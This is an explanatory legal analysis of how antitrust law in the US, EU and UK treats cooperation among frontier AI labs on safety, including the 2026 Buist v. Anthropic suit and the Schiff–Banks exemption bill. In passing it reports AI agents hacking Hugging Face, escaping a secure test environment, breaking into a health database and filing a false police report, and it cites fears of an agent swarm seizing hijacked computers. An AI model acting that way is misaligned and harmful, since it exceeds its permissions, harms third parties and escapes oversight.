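A laboratory that warns others about a new way to steal model weights gives up nothing, and the others can respond as they like. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an arrangement for its members to share such information. But an incident report could also reveal what an unreleased model can do or when it will launch, which could help rivals coordinate. A neutral body can remove those details before passing the report on.

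Joint testing carries slightly more risk because the testers see a competitor's product. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each could find faults that the other had missed, and such complementary skills help justify an agreement under Article 101(3). They would learn more from unreleased models but would also see what the rival was about to sell, so the testers should report only to safety staff. Sharing computing power for tests carries a similar risk, because rivals whose costs are nearly the same can coordinate their prices more easily. That risk stays small as long as the shared computing is a minor part of each company's costs.

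Common evaluation standards affect how an entire industry judges its products, so it matters more who writes them. They should be open to small developers and their critics, and should leave every company free to run harder tests and advertise the results. The German carmakers could lawfully standardise a filler neck, but they could not lawfully agree to stop improving the performance of their exhaust systems.

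Developers that adopt a common release threshold promise not to sell a model that fails a test, which takes a product away from customers. If each developer publishes its own threshold and can change it alone, there may be no agreement, even if the thresholds are similar. If they sign a contract, an American plaintiff could cite the delayed models as lost output. The developers might reply that the threshold makes customers trust AI and buy more of it. The plaintiff would then suggest publishing the test results instead, which would inform customers without removing their choice. That would be a strong answer for any fault that customers care about.

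Under European law, the result would depend on whose benefits count. Suppose a threshold delays new models by a month, which costs customers $500 million in lost use, and prevents $3 billion of damage from fraud and hacking. If only a tenth of that damage would have fallen on the developers' customers, they gain $300 million and end up $200 million worse off. On the reasoning in the washing-machine decision, the wider benefit might be enough. But the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors require customers to share enough of the wider benefit to make up for their loss, so at least a sixth of the prevented damage would have to be damage that would have fallen on them.

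Agreed limits on training or on the pace of improvement carry the most risk, because they restrict the main thing that frontier developers compete on. *Buist v. Anthropic*, the September 2026 lawsuit reported by Scripps News, alleges an agreement of this kind. The form still matters. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines four versions of a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which a dangerous test result at one laboratory leads the others to pause similar work:

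- Each laboratory decides for itself, under public pressure. With no agreement, express or implied, there is little antitrust risk.
- The laboratories sign a contract to pause. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as an output restriction and apply the per se rule.
- Each laboratory makes a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere. One company's failure would still stop another's work, but an independent auditor and objective tests would give the laboratories an argument for the rule of reason.
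- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not break antitrust law.

The lack of a contract between the laboratories probably would not, by itself, exempt the auditor version from section 1. If each laboratory joins because it knows the others are joining, a court could infer a single agreement among them all.

### Where the lawyers disagree

Specialists mostly agree about the lower end of the ranking. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage and others recommended that developers share incidents and test one another's systems, and did not think antitrust law had to prevent useful cooperation. They stressed that details matter, since a standard set without fair procedures carries more risk. They also called for research on which forms of cooperation are safe. In September 2026, Miller also argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers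 have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

Hua and Belfield (Belfield also worked on the 2020 report) examine fourteen kinds of cooperation under EU law, including OpenAI's promise to assist a rival. They conclude that companies can avoid serious problems if they structure the cooperation carefully. Their paper appeared in spring 2021, a few months before the Commission fined the German carmakers for an agreement that limited only technical development. The fines make it harder to apply their conclusion to an agreement on the pace of AI research, however carefully the companies write it.

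Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive the rule of reason, but worries that developers will avoid cooperating anyway. A lawful project can still lead to an investigation, a private lawsuit and bad publicity. In December 2024, the DOJ and FTC also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been American companies' main official guide on the subject. They began work on a replacement in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Anthropic has asked for clearer rules, which supports Felstead's concern, though a company that would rather not cooperate could also use legal doubt as an excuse.

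Experts disagree most sharply about whether judges may weigh safety against competition at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of unnamed antitrust experts on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. One thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but added that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards under the pretext of safety. Another objected that the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from offsetting harm to competition with benefits of a different kind.

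The second expert has the better reading of American law when the people protected are not customers. The Supreme Court was considering unsafe bridges and buildings, which endanger the public as well as the client, and still refused to count the danger. Hua and Belfield describe Article 101(3) as similar to the rule of reason. Both involve similar weighing, but European officials may count some benefits that an American court would have to ignore. An agreement to hold back a dangerous model could therefore earn an exemption under EU law and still be illegal in the United States. Because the leading laboratories are American, they would have to satisfy the stricter law.

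## A worked case: the 2026 proposal to slow AI development together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down together. Leading figures at three competitors endorsed the idea the same day, and within a week subscribers had sued all four companies, alleging an illegal agreement. An agreement to limit the pace of development carries more legal risk than any other kind of cooperation between laboratories. The evidence that these companies made one consists mostly of an essay and some social media posts.

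### The essay and the replies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He considered current models worth studying, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

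He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access that employees have. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
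3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second step is a coordinated slowdown in the antitrust sense. Amodei added that pacing means only taking enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm they are safe, not halting training.

Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, summarises the complaint's account of the replies to the essay. Within about an hour, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

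Two days later Altman said progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and that the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman's exact words about not waiting are narrower than that summary. As quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements and said OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". That work could mean agreeing with rivals on the pace of development, or it could mean admitting evaluators and publishing tests.

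### What the subscribers claim

Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California on 18 September. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They make a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

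The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that they cite only executives' public statements and press reports, not internal documents or confidential witnesses. But they also allege some private coordination in a working group of company representatives that has met regularly since July.

They object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. As the Associated Press reported, they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption.

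The plaintiffs had served all four companies by 3 October, but none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October, and the court set a first case conference for 23 December. The table separates what the executives have said in public, what the plaintiffs allege, and what a court would still have to infer.

| Issue | Public statements | Allegation | Inference still needed |
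|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal | Amodei called for coordinated limits on the rate of progress | The essay was an offer to competitors | He wanted a commitment from them, not just a debate |
| The replies | Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed; Altman promised to admit evaluators | The replies accepted the offer | They also promised a slower pace |
| The talks | Lehane confirmed several weeks of work among three companies | A working group has met since July | The group discussed pace |
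| The effect | Altman said progress should be slower than it could be | The agreement has changed decisions on investment and releases | Any delay came from the agreement |

### Whether there was an agreement

Before a plaintiff can see any of the companies' files, its complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. The Supreme Court set this requirement in *Twombly* (2007), a case about telephone companies that stayed out of each other's territories, and ruled that similar behaviour alone does not meet it.

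In addition to evidence of similar behaviour, the *Buist* plaintiffs have a helpful precedent in *Interstate Circuit* (1939). Two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and demanded that they make cheaper cinemas charge a minimum price. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to each other. It was enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action and took part. Amodei likewise addressed his essay to the whole industry, and everyone who replied could see the other replies.

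But the distributors changed their contracts, while the AI executives mostly expressed an opinion. Altman made the only specific promise among the replies, and it concerned evaluators, who do not limit the pace of development. To connect that promise to a slowdown, the plaintiffs would need evidence from the private talks, such as minutes showing that the participants discussed training runs or release dates.

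The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew the plan was legally risky, and that going ahead without one shows intent. This inference is weak because the waiver he requested covered only "certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies could have avoided those conversations and held others that were clearly lawful. Punishing companies for requesting waivers would also discourage future requests.

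Some of the talks may be protected. Since *Noerr* (1961), rivals have been free to lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. If the working group was preparing a request for legislation, its meetings would be a poor basis for a cartel case. That protection would not cover a side agreement to slow development before a law passed.

The evidence also differs from company to company. Lehane's statement covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs have little more than Musk's post against SpaceXAI, so a court could dismiss that claim and let the rest continue. The public record makes it plausible that the other three companies cooperated on safety, but much less certain that they agreed to limit their pace.

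### Whether a slower pace is a limit on output

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement on pace, they will want the court to treat it like a cartel's production quota, which is illegal whether or not anyone proves its effects. They argue that subscribers pay for the company's best model and steady improvements to it, so improvement is part of what the company sells.

The comparison with a quota isn't exact, because a company that slows its research can use the spare chips to serve customers. Suppose it uses 60 percent of its computing power for research and 40 percent for customers. If it moves a tenth of the research share to customers, their share rises from 40 to 46 percent of the total, which is 15 percent more capacity. The agreement might then increase the amount of service now but lower quality in the future, with subscribers getting faster answers and higher usage limits while they wait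 longer for the next model.

That complication gives a judge a reason to look at effects, perhaps with the shorter rule-of-reason analysis that the Supreme Court used for the dentists who withheld X-rays. A signed contract with numerical limits on training would be much closer to a quota. Under either the full or the shorter analysis, the plaintiffs could probably establish market power. According to the market shares alleged against Microsoft in *Bryant*, the four defendants had 78 to 86 percent of American consumer chat in mid-2025.

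The defendants would then need to show a benefit to competition. They could not rely on the danger itself, because the Supreme Court rejected that defence when the engineers raised it. They could argue that customers will buy more AI if they trust it. The plaintiffs' best reply would be that embedded evaluators, Amodei's own first step, could build that trust without any agreement on pace.

### What subscribers can show so soon

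The plaintiffs allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that the price stayed the same while the product improved less than it would have under competition. Antitrust complaints are usually about a price increase.

An invented example shows how such a loss would grow. Suppose competition would have raised the monthly value of a subscription by $1 each month, and the agreement halves that increase. After t months, the subscriber is losing 0.5t dollars a month and has lost 0.25t² dollars in total. Six days after the agreement, when the plaintiffs sued, the total is one cent. After a year it is $36, or $108 when tripled. Across ten million subscribers, a year's tripled loss would exceed $1 billion.

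Even the one cent is generous, because a model takes months to develop. As Levine explains, the plaintiffs concede that the effect on products had not yet appeared. This is a serious problem for the damages claim, which requires an injury that has already happened. It matters less for the injunction, because section 16 of the Clayton Act also covers threatened losses. A judge could therefore reject the damages claim as premature and still let the plaintiffs seek an injunction against the agreement. The injunction would only forbid the companies to coordinate, so each could still decide on its own to slow down.

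The plaintiffs must also show that the agreement caused any delay. On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A company with that problem might well have paused without any agreement. METR also estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which gives little sign of a slowdown. The plaintiffs could answer that progress would have been faster still without the agreement, but they would need an expert to estimate how fast, and the expert would have no similar industry without an alleged agreement to use as a comparison.

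Each side in *Buist* can draw on a related suit. A federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim that ChatGPT users had brought against Microsoft over its exclusive cloud contract, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. But Microsoft failed to move the users' claims into arbitration. OpenAI may have a better chance of forcing arbitration, because it sells the subscriptions itself and its terms have required American consumers to arbitrate disputes one by one. If it succeeds, few users would start a case alone over $36.

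### The same facts under European and British law

The European Commission would have an easier task than the *Buist* plaintiffs, because it does not need an injured subscriber to act. It can also treat public statements as a way of coordinating. In 2016 it accepted promises from fourteen container shipping lines after objecting that their public announcements of future price rises could help them align prices. It did not find that they had broken the law. Statements about slowing research could raise a similar concern if rivals could learn a company's plans from them.

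The European Commission's president has backed the call to slow frontier AI development, while its antitrust chief has defended competition. The president's support does not give developers legal permission to take part. Under EU law, companies may escape liability for conduct that the law requires, but not for conduct that officials only encourage.

In Britain, the CMA would first ask whether an American agreement affected UK trade directly enough. British customers use all four companies' products, so a firm agreement on release dates would probably meet that test. A general promise to be careful might not, because its effect would not be immediate or easy to foresee.

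### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed more specifically that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a laboratory pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

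Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p). For example, if a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity that no model may go below without approved safeguards.

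Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that perplexity is easy to game and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. That training teaches a model to complete tasks, so it could become much better at hacking without becoming any better at predicting text.

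Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of about 5.7. Both predict the passage equally well, because each needs about 500 bits to encode it, but the second model's higher perplexity makes it look weaker. An agreement would have to use bits per character instead, and keep the test passages secret so that nobody could train on them.

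A published measure has a clear legal advantage because customers and officials can see it, and the companies have less room to decide in private whose model is too dangerous. In 1921 the Supreme Court condemned hardwood producers who exchanged detailed sales reports while their association urged them not to produce too much. In 1925 it allowed makers of maple flooring to share average costs and past sales, which they also made public. By that standard, publishing perplexity scores is probably lawful, but promising not to go below a given score is a restriction even if the promise is public.

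The yardstick would also make a restriction easier to enforce. Suppose each laboratory earns 10 a month while everyone respects the limit, 16 while it secretly breaks it, and 4 once the others find out and the agreement collapses. Over 24 months, a laboratory that complies earns 240. One that cheats undetected for k months earns 16k + 4(24 − k), or 96 + 12k, so cheating is more profitable only if it goes undetected for more than 12 months. A test that exposes cheating within three months would therefore keep the laboratories in compliance. Safety advocates want a slowdown to have this kind of monitoring, which antitrust enforcers also look for when they suspect a cartel.

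The yardstick would therefore help the agreement last, but the agreement would still be illegal. It would be more useful in a statute, or to an independent body that set the limits and judged the safeguards itself. If the laboratories judged each other's safeguards, they could hold back a rival by finding its evidence inadequate.

Kaplan's figures carry a smaller risk of the same kind. They covered three unreleased models, so competitors could learn from them how far ahead Anthropic was. A plaintiff might present the exchange as another public offer and reply, but it would be a poor example of acceptance because Kaplan rejected the main term.

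### Who may set the pace

The choice between limiting speed and limiting level also decides which company benefits. Suppose the leading model scores 100, a follower scores 90, and both gain 4 points a month. If both companies halve their speed, the follower needs five months to reach the leader's current score instead of two and a half. If they instead agree on a ceiling of 104, the leader stops after one month and the follower catches up after three and a half, unless the leader first satisfies the safeguards test. A leader should therefore prefer a limit on speed, and a follower should prefer a limit on level. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress and wrote that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Altman and Brockman, whose company had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue, proposed limits on level. Both sides may be sincere,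 but their commercial interests mean that neither is a neutral judge of which limit is best.

Karpf makes this objection to Amodei's plan. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In Karpf's view, every step of the plan would help Anthropic, and the company would revise any that got in its way. He compares embedded evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He would rather see the state act, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could already do more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

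Anthropic's record partly supports Karpf, because in February the company had dropped its promise to pause. But he goes too far in saying Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company and said the second step would need their support. He also argued that a slower pace would give the public more time to decide how society should use AI. His plan is still vague about who would choose the limit, the decision in which a company has the largest conflict of interest.

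The *Buist* plaintiffs would leave each company to choose its own speed and answer for the results. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. But individual choice also produced the competitive pressure that more than a thousand laboratory employees complained about in July, and an injunction would leave that pressure in place.

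On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a state court in San Francisco to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies to freeze development of their most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute that, despite its name, covers many kinds of unlawful business practices. The complaint lists incidents in which AI agents allegedly broke into an Australian health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report. The plaintiffs also quote the companies' own executives warning of catastrophic harm.

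The companies behind the four leading models face one lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for failing to stop. They could obey a court-ordered freeze without any agreement among themselves. A settlement in which they agreed on a pace would carry more antitrust risk, because the Supreme Court ruled in a 2013 case about drug patents that settling a lawsuit does not shield an agreement from antitrust law. To order a freeze, a judge would have to set a technical limit for an entire industry on the evidence of one case, and the order would not bind developers in China. A legislature could hear from more of the people affected and revise the limit as models change.

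## Giving rivals legal permission to cooperate on safety

Advance permission can remove some of the legal doubt that keeps laboratories from working together on safety, even when doing so is probably lawful. Miller argues that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight without a waiver. The table compares them with a new exemption, direct regulation and a British alternative.

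| Route | What it covers | Who decides | Time | Protection | How companies or officials could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter or FTC advisory opinion | One specific plan | The agency | Often months | That agency probably won't sue; others still can | Describe a plan in harmless terms, then go further |
| Registration under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Nobody; the companies file a notice | About a month | Rule of reason, no triple damages | Use research meetings to discuss business |
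| Standards body | Common tests and methods | The body's members | Often years | Similar, but for the body and not its members | Write a standard that rivals can't meet |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Cooperation that helps national defence | The president's officials and the Attorney General | Months | Defence to federal and state antitrust claims | Favour chosen companies |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress lists | Congress, then the courts | Months or years to pass | Full defence if the companies meet the conditions | Present a commercial slowdown as safety |
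| Direct regulation | Whatever the law requires | Congress and a regulator | Months or years to pass | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Leading companies shape the rules |
| CMA guidance on environmental agreements | Environmental cooperation in the UK | The CMA | Weeks or months | No CMA fine; private claims remain | Exaggerate the benefits |

### Asking the agencies first

A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. Felstead explains that the department will reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Even a favorable reply states only what the department intends at the time. The FTC's advisory opinions give companies slightly more protection. The commission can withdraw an opinion, but it will not pursue a company for what it did while relying on the opinion in good faith.

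In late 2025 Felstead knew of no laboratory that had asked for a review letter. Laboratories may hold back because the department might decline to state its intentions, which would leave them no better informed and worried about an investigation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) adds that reviews often take months. It also cites testimony that foreign models now match American capabilities within four to six months, so a slow review could outlast the lead the companies wanted to protect.

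The agencies can work faster when they choose to. In March 2020 they promised to answer pandemic-related requests about public health within a week of receiving the facts. In early April the Justice Department cleared a joint plan by five medical suppliers.

General guidance would spare companies from asking the agencies about each plan. The guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024 contained "safety zones", including one for joint research that faced at least three independent competing efforts. With four frontier developers, even a project between two of them would leave only two others, so a test based on the number of outside competitors would exclude almost every useful project. A safety zone for AI would have to depend instead on what the companies discuss.

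### Registering research or using a standards body

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures under federal and similar state antitrust laws. If the companies also register the venture, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, not three times that amount. The companies may also recover their legal fees if they win. To register, they must file within 90 days of signing their agreement, and the government normally publishes a notice within 30 days of the filing.

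Felstead thinks joint work on test methods and shared benchmarks would probably qualify. A pause would not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. He suggests amending the Act to allow pauses in response to a specific danger, through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process".

Just Security objects that the Act suits formal contracts, while researchers who find an urgent fault need to contact their counterparts directly. The laboratories could meet much of this objection by signing and registering one general contract before any emergency. Their lawyers would still have to check that a particular call fell within the contract, but that should take less time than a full antitrust analysis.

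The Act also protects a standards body if its procedures are open and balanced and it hears appeals, but this protection does not cover the companies whose employees write the standards. A standards body is a sensible place to develop a common test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but it is far too slow for sharing a warning about stolen model weights.

### A voluntary agreement for national defence

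Felstead mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act only as a subject for future work, but it offers much stronger protection than registration. It works as follows:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds conditions that may directly threaten national defence.
2. Officials and companies draft an agreement at meetings that a government official chairs. The Justice Department and the FTC may attend, and the government keeps a full transcript.
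3. The Attorney General consults the FTC's chair and must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose.
4. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

Companies that follow the agreement have a defence to federal and state antitrust claims, unless the plaintiff shows that their purpose was to break antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment, about five months after the president declared a national emergency.

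The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. An agreement to prevent the theft of a model that could attack power grids would probably qualify, but an agreement to slow AI research in general would be less likely to. The president's officials decide when to begin an agreement and which companies to invite, so they could exclude a company they dislike or press an unwilling one to join.

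### Britain's guidance on environmental agreements

In October 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its Green Agreements Guidance, which explains how competitors can cooperate on environmental goals. Companies can bring the CMA a draft agreement and ask for informal advice. If the CMA raises no concerns, or the companies fix the ones it raises, it does not expect to take action. It will not fine them if it later changes its mind, as long as they disclosed the relevant facts. It also publishes its advice for others to use. The first case, in December 2023, was a Fairtrade Foundation plan for supermarkets to commit to buying more Fairtrade produce.

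The CMA could offer the same procedure for AI safety without new legislation. Its generous method of counting climate benefits would be harder to apply to AI, because the British government publishes a value for a tonne of carbon but nobody has a comparable figure for catastrophic AI risk. Private claimants could still sue, as they can after an American review letter.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

Congress has solved a similar problem in cybersecurity. In April 2014 the American antitrust agencies said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Their statement could not prevent private or state lawsuits, so in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts such sharing from antitrust law.

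On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, with a companion bill in the House. It would extend the 2015 approach to six AI risks:

- theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
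- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a large loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off
- self-improvement by AI that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

Companies could share information and help each other with any of these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first sent the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. Companies that were sued would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their action had a purpose other than addressing the risk.

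The strongest evidence for the information-sharing provision is about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another model's answers. Just Security reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed information pointing to industrial-scale distillation by Chinese laboratories. The clues needed to stop it are spread across many companies. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. This testimony is more convincing than a general complaint that antitrust law blocks safety work, because distillation costs these companies money, so they would gain by cooperating against it.

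Tim Schnabel and a co-author, who wrote the Just Security article, have a stake in the bill because they developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors' offices. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI made a shrewder argument for the bill in a statement from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Gandhi said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

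The argument for joint delays is that restricting a new model to trusted partners slows distillation only if every developer with a comparable model does the same. Developers might also want to agree to give government evaluators more than 30 days with a model, so that none of them loses ground by waiting. But the bill places few limits on such agreements. The companies must send a notice but don't have to wait for an answer. The department must keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn why a product was late. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and has no expiry date. It rules out price fixing, market division and boycotts under the information-sharing provision, but does not repeat this for delays.

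An earlier version, which Representative Bob Latta offered in the U.S. House of Representatives in June as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave officials more control. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well, and either agency could have sought an injunction if it found them "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, the Attorney General can stop an agreement only if the companies fail to prove their purpose or the agreement is likely to increase the listed risks overall. A sincere agreement to wait a year could therefore remain in force even if a month would have been enough. The new wording does protect companies from officials who might withdraw the exemption for political reasons. Congress could keep that protection and still let a judge consider whether a delay is longer than necessary.

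The bill may also give companies less certainty than its supporters expect. They would usually have to prove their defence, often after long and expensive litigation. A leading developer nearly always gains when its rivals wait, and if an executive celebrated that gain in an email, the commercial purpose could look substantial.

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried earlier in the year to secure a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, but the attempt failed.

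### How officials and experts responded

According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity and questioned why they were asking for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. The two requests can be consistent, because a company that fears slowing down alone would benefit from either. But a law that set the limits would remove most of the need for an exemption, so companies that want both should explain what the exemption would add.

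Ferguson does not oppose all guidance on cooperation. Felstead notes that Ferguson dissented when the FTC voted to withdraw the old collaboration guidelines. Also in September, a top US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem, Law360 reported. Laboratories that want legal clarity could submit a specific plan for review.

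By October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, a term implying that the leaders wanted to protect their position from competitors. That criticism is weak if the leaders slow only their own research, because followers then have time to catch up, but it is stronger if the leaders act together against distillation, which is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. The Schiff–Banks bill is aimed mainly at four foreign countries, but its clause on unauthorised access could also reach an American start-up if its copying created a substantial risk of one of the listed harms.

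Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel in November rejected a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One argued that officials can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. Another asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for review letters. Panellists also expressed support for a standards body and for direct regulation, and at least one was willing to accept an exemption. The Chamber published neither names nor a count, so the panel shows the range of opinion better than the size of the majority. The guidance most panellists preferred would not stop private lawsuits, so it would not have prevented *Buist*.

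*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, but proposes a structure for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Without immunity, the companies could still be sued over the talks, but well-designed meeting rules would make those suits harder to win.

### Replacing private agreement with regulation

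In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If a statute required developers to stop at a specified level of capability, each could comply without consulting the others. But the statute would protect developers only when they did what it required. If it ordered a one-month delay and they agreed on three months, they would have no protection for the other two.

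An April article in Lawfare gives two reasons why a regulator would struggle. Much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's risk is secret or exists only in the heads of laboratory staff, and AI changes much faster than law. These are good reasons to let laboratories share technical information with each other and with the government, but weaker reasons to let competitors decide how long everyone should wait, because a regulator can obtain the same information and has no product to sell.

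Congress was considering such laws in the autumn. Semafor reported in September that Senator Ted Cruz was working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, and that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

### A checklist for a narrow permission

A sensible approach would permit companies to share safety information and technical help but leave decisions about joint delays to a regulator. The table lists six conditions for this permission and compares them with the Schiff–Banks bill.

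| Condition | Suggested rule | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Listed subjects | Name the topics, such as attacks, stolen weights, dangerous test results and safeguards | Lists six risks, some of them broad |
| No talk of prices or release plans | Ban both, along with costs and sales forecasts | Does not permit exchanges of price or cost information; allows agreements on release |
| Government observer | An official attends and can stop the discussion | None |
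| Published minutes | Publish within 30 days, holding back details only while attackers could use them | Notices of delays stay secret |
| Expiry date | End after three years unless Congress renews it | None |
| Right of challenge | Let customers, rivals and states ask a court to end an exchange | Private suits only over conduct outside the exemption |

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides for official oversight, transcripts and an expiry date. Congress could reuse these safeguards but would need to adapt them for emergencies. For example, a laboratory that discovers a theft at night should be able to warn other laboratories at once and send the official observer a recording the next day.

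An expiry date forces Congress to check whether the permission is working, but it can also end a useful law for unrelated reasons. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law. A short automatic extension would reduce that risk.

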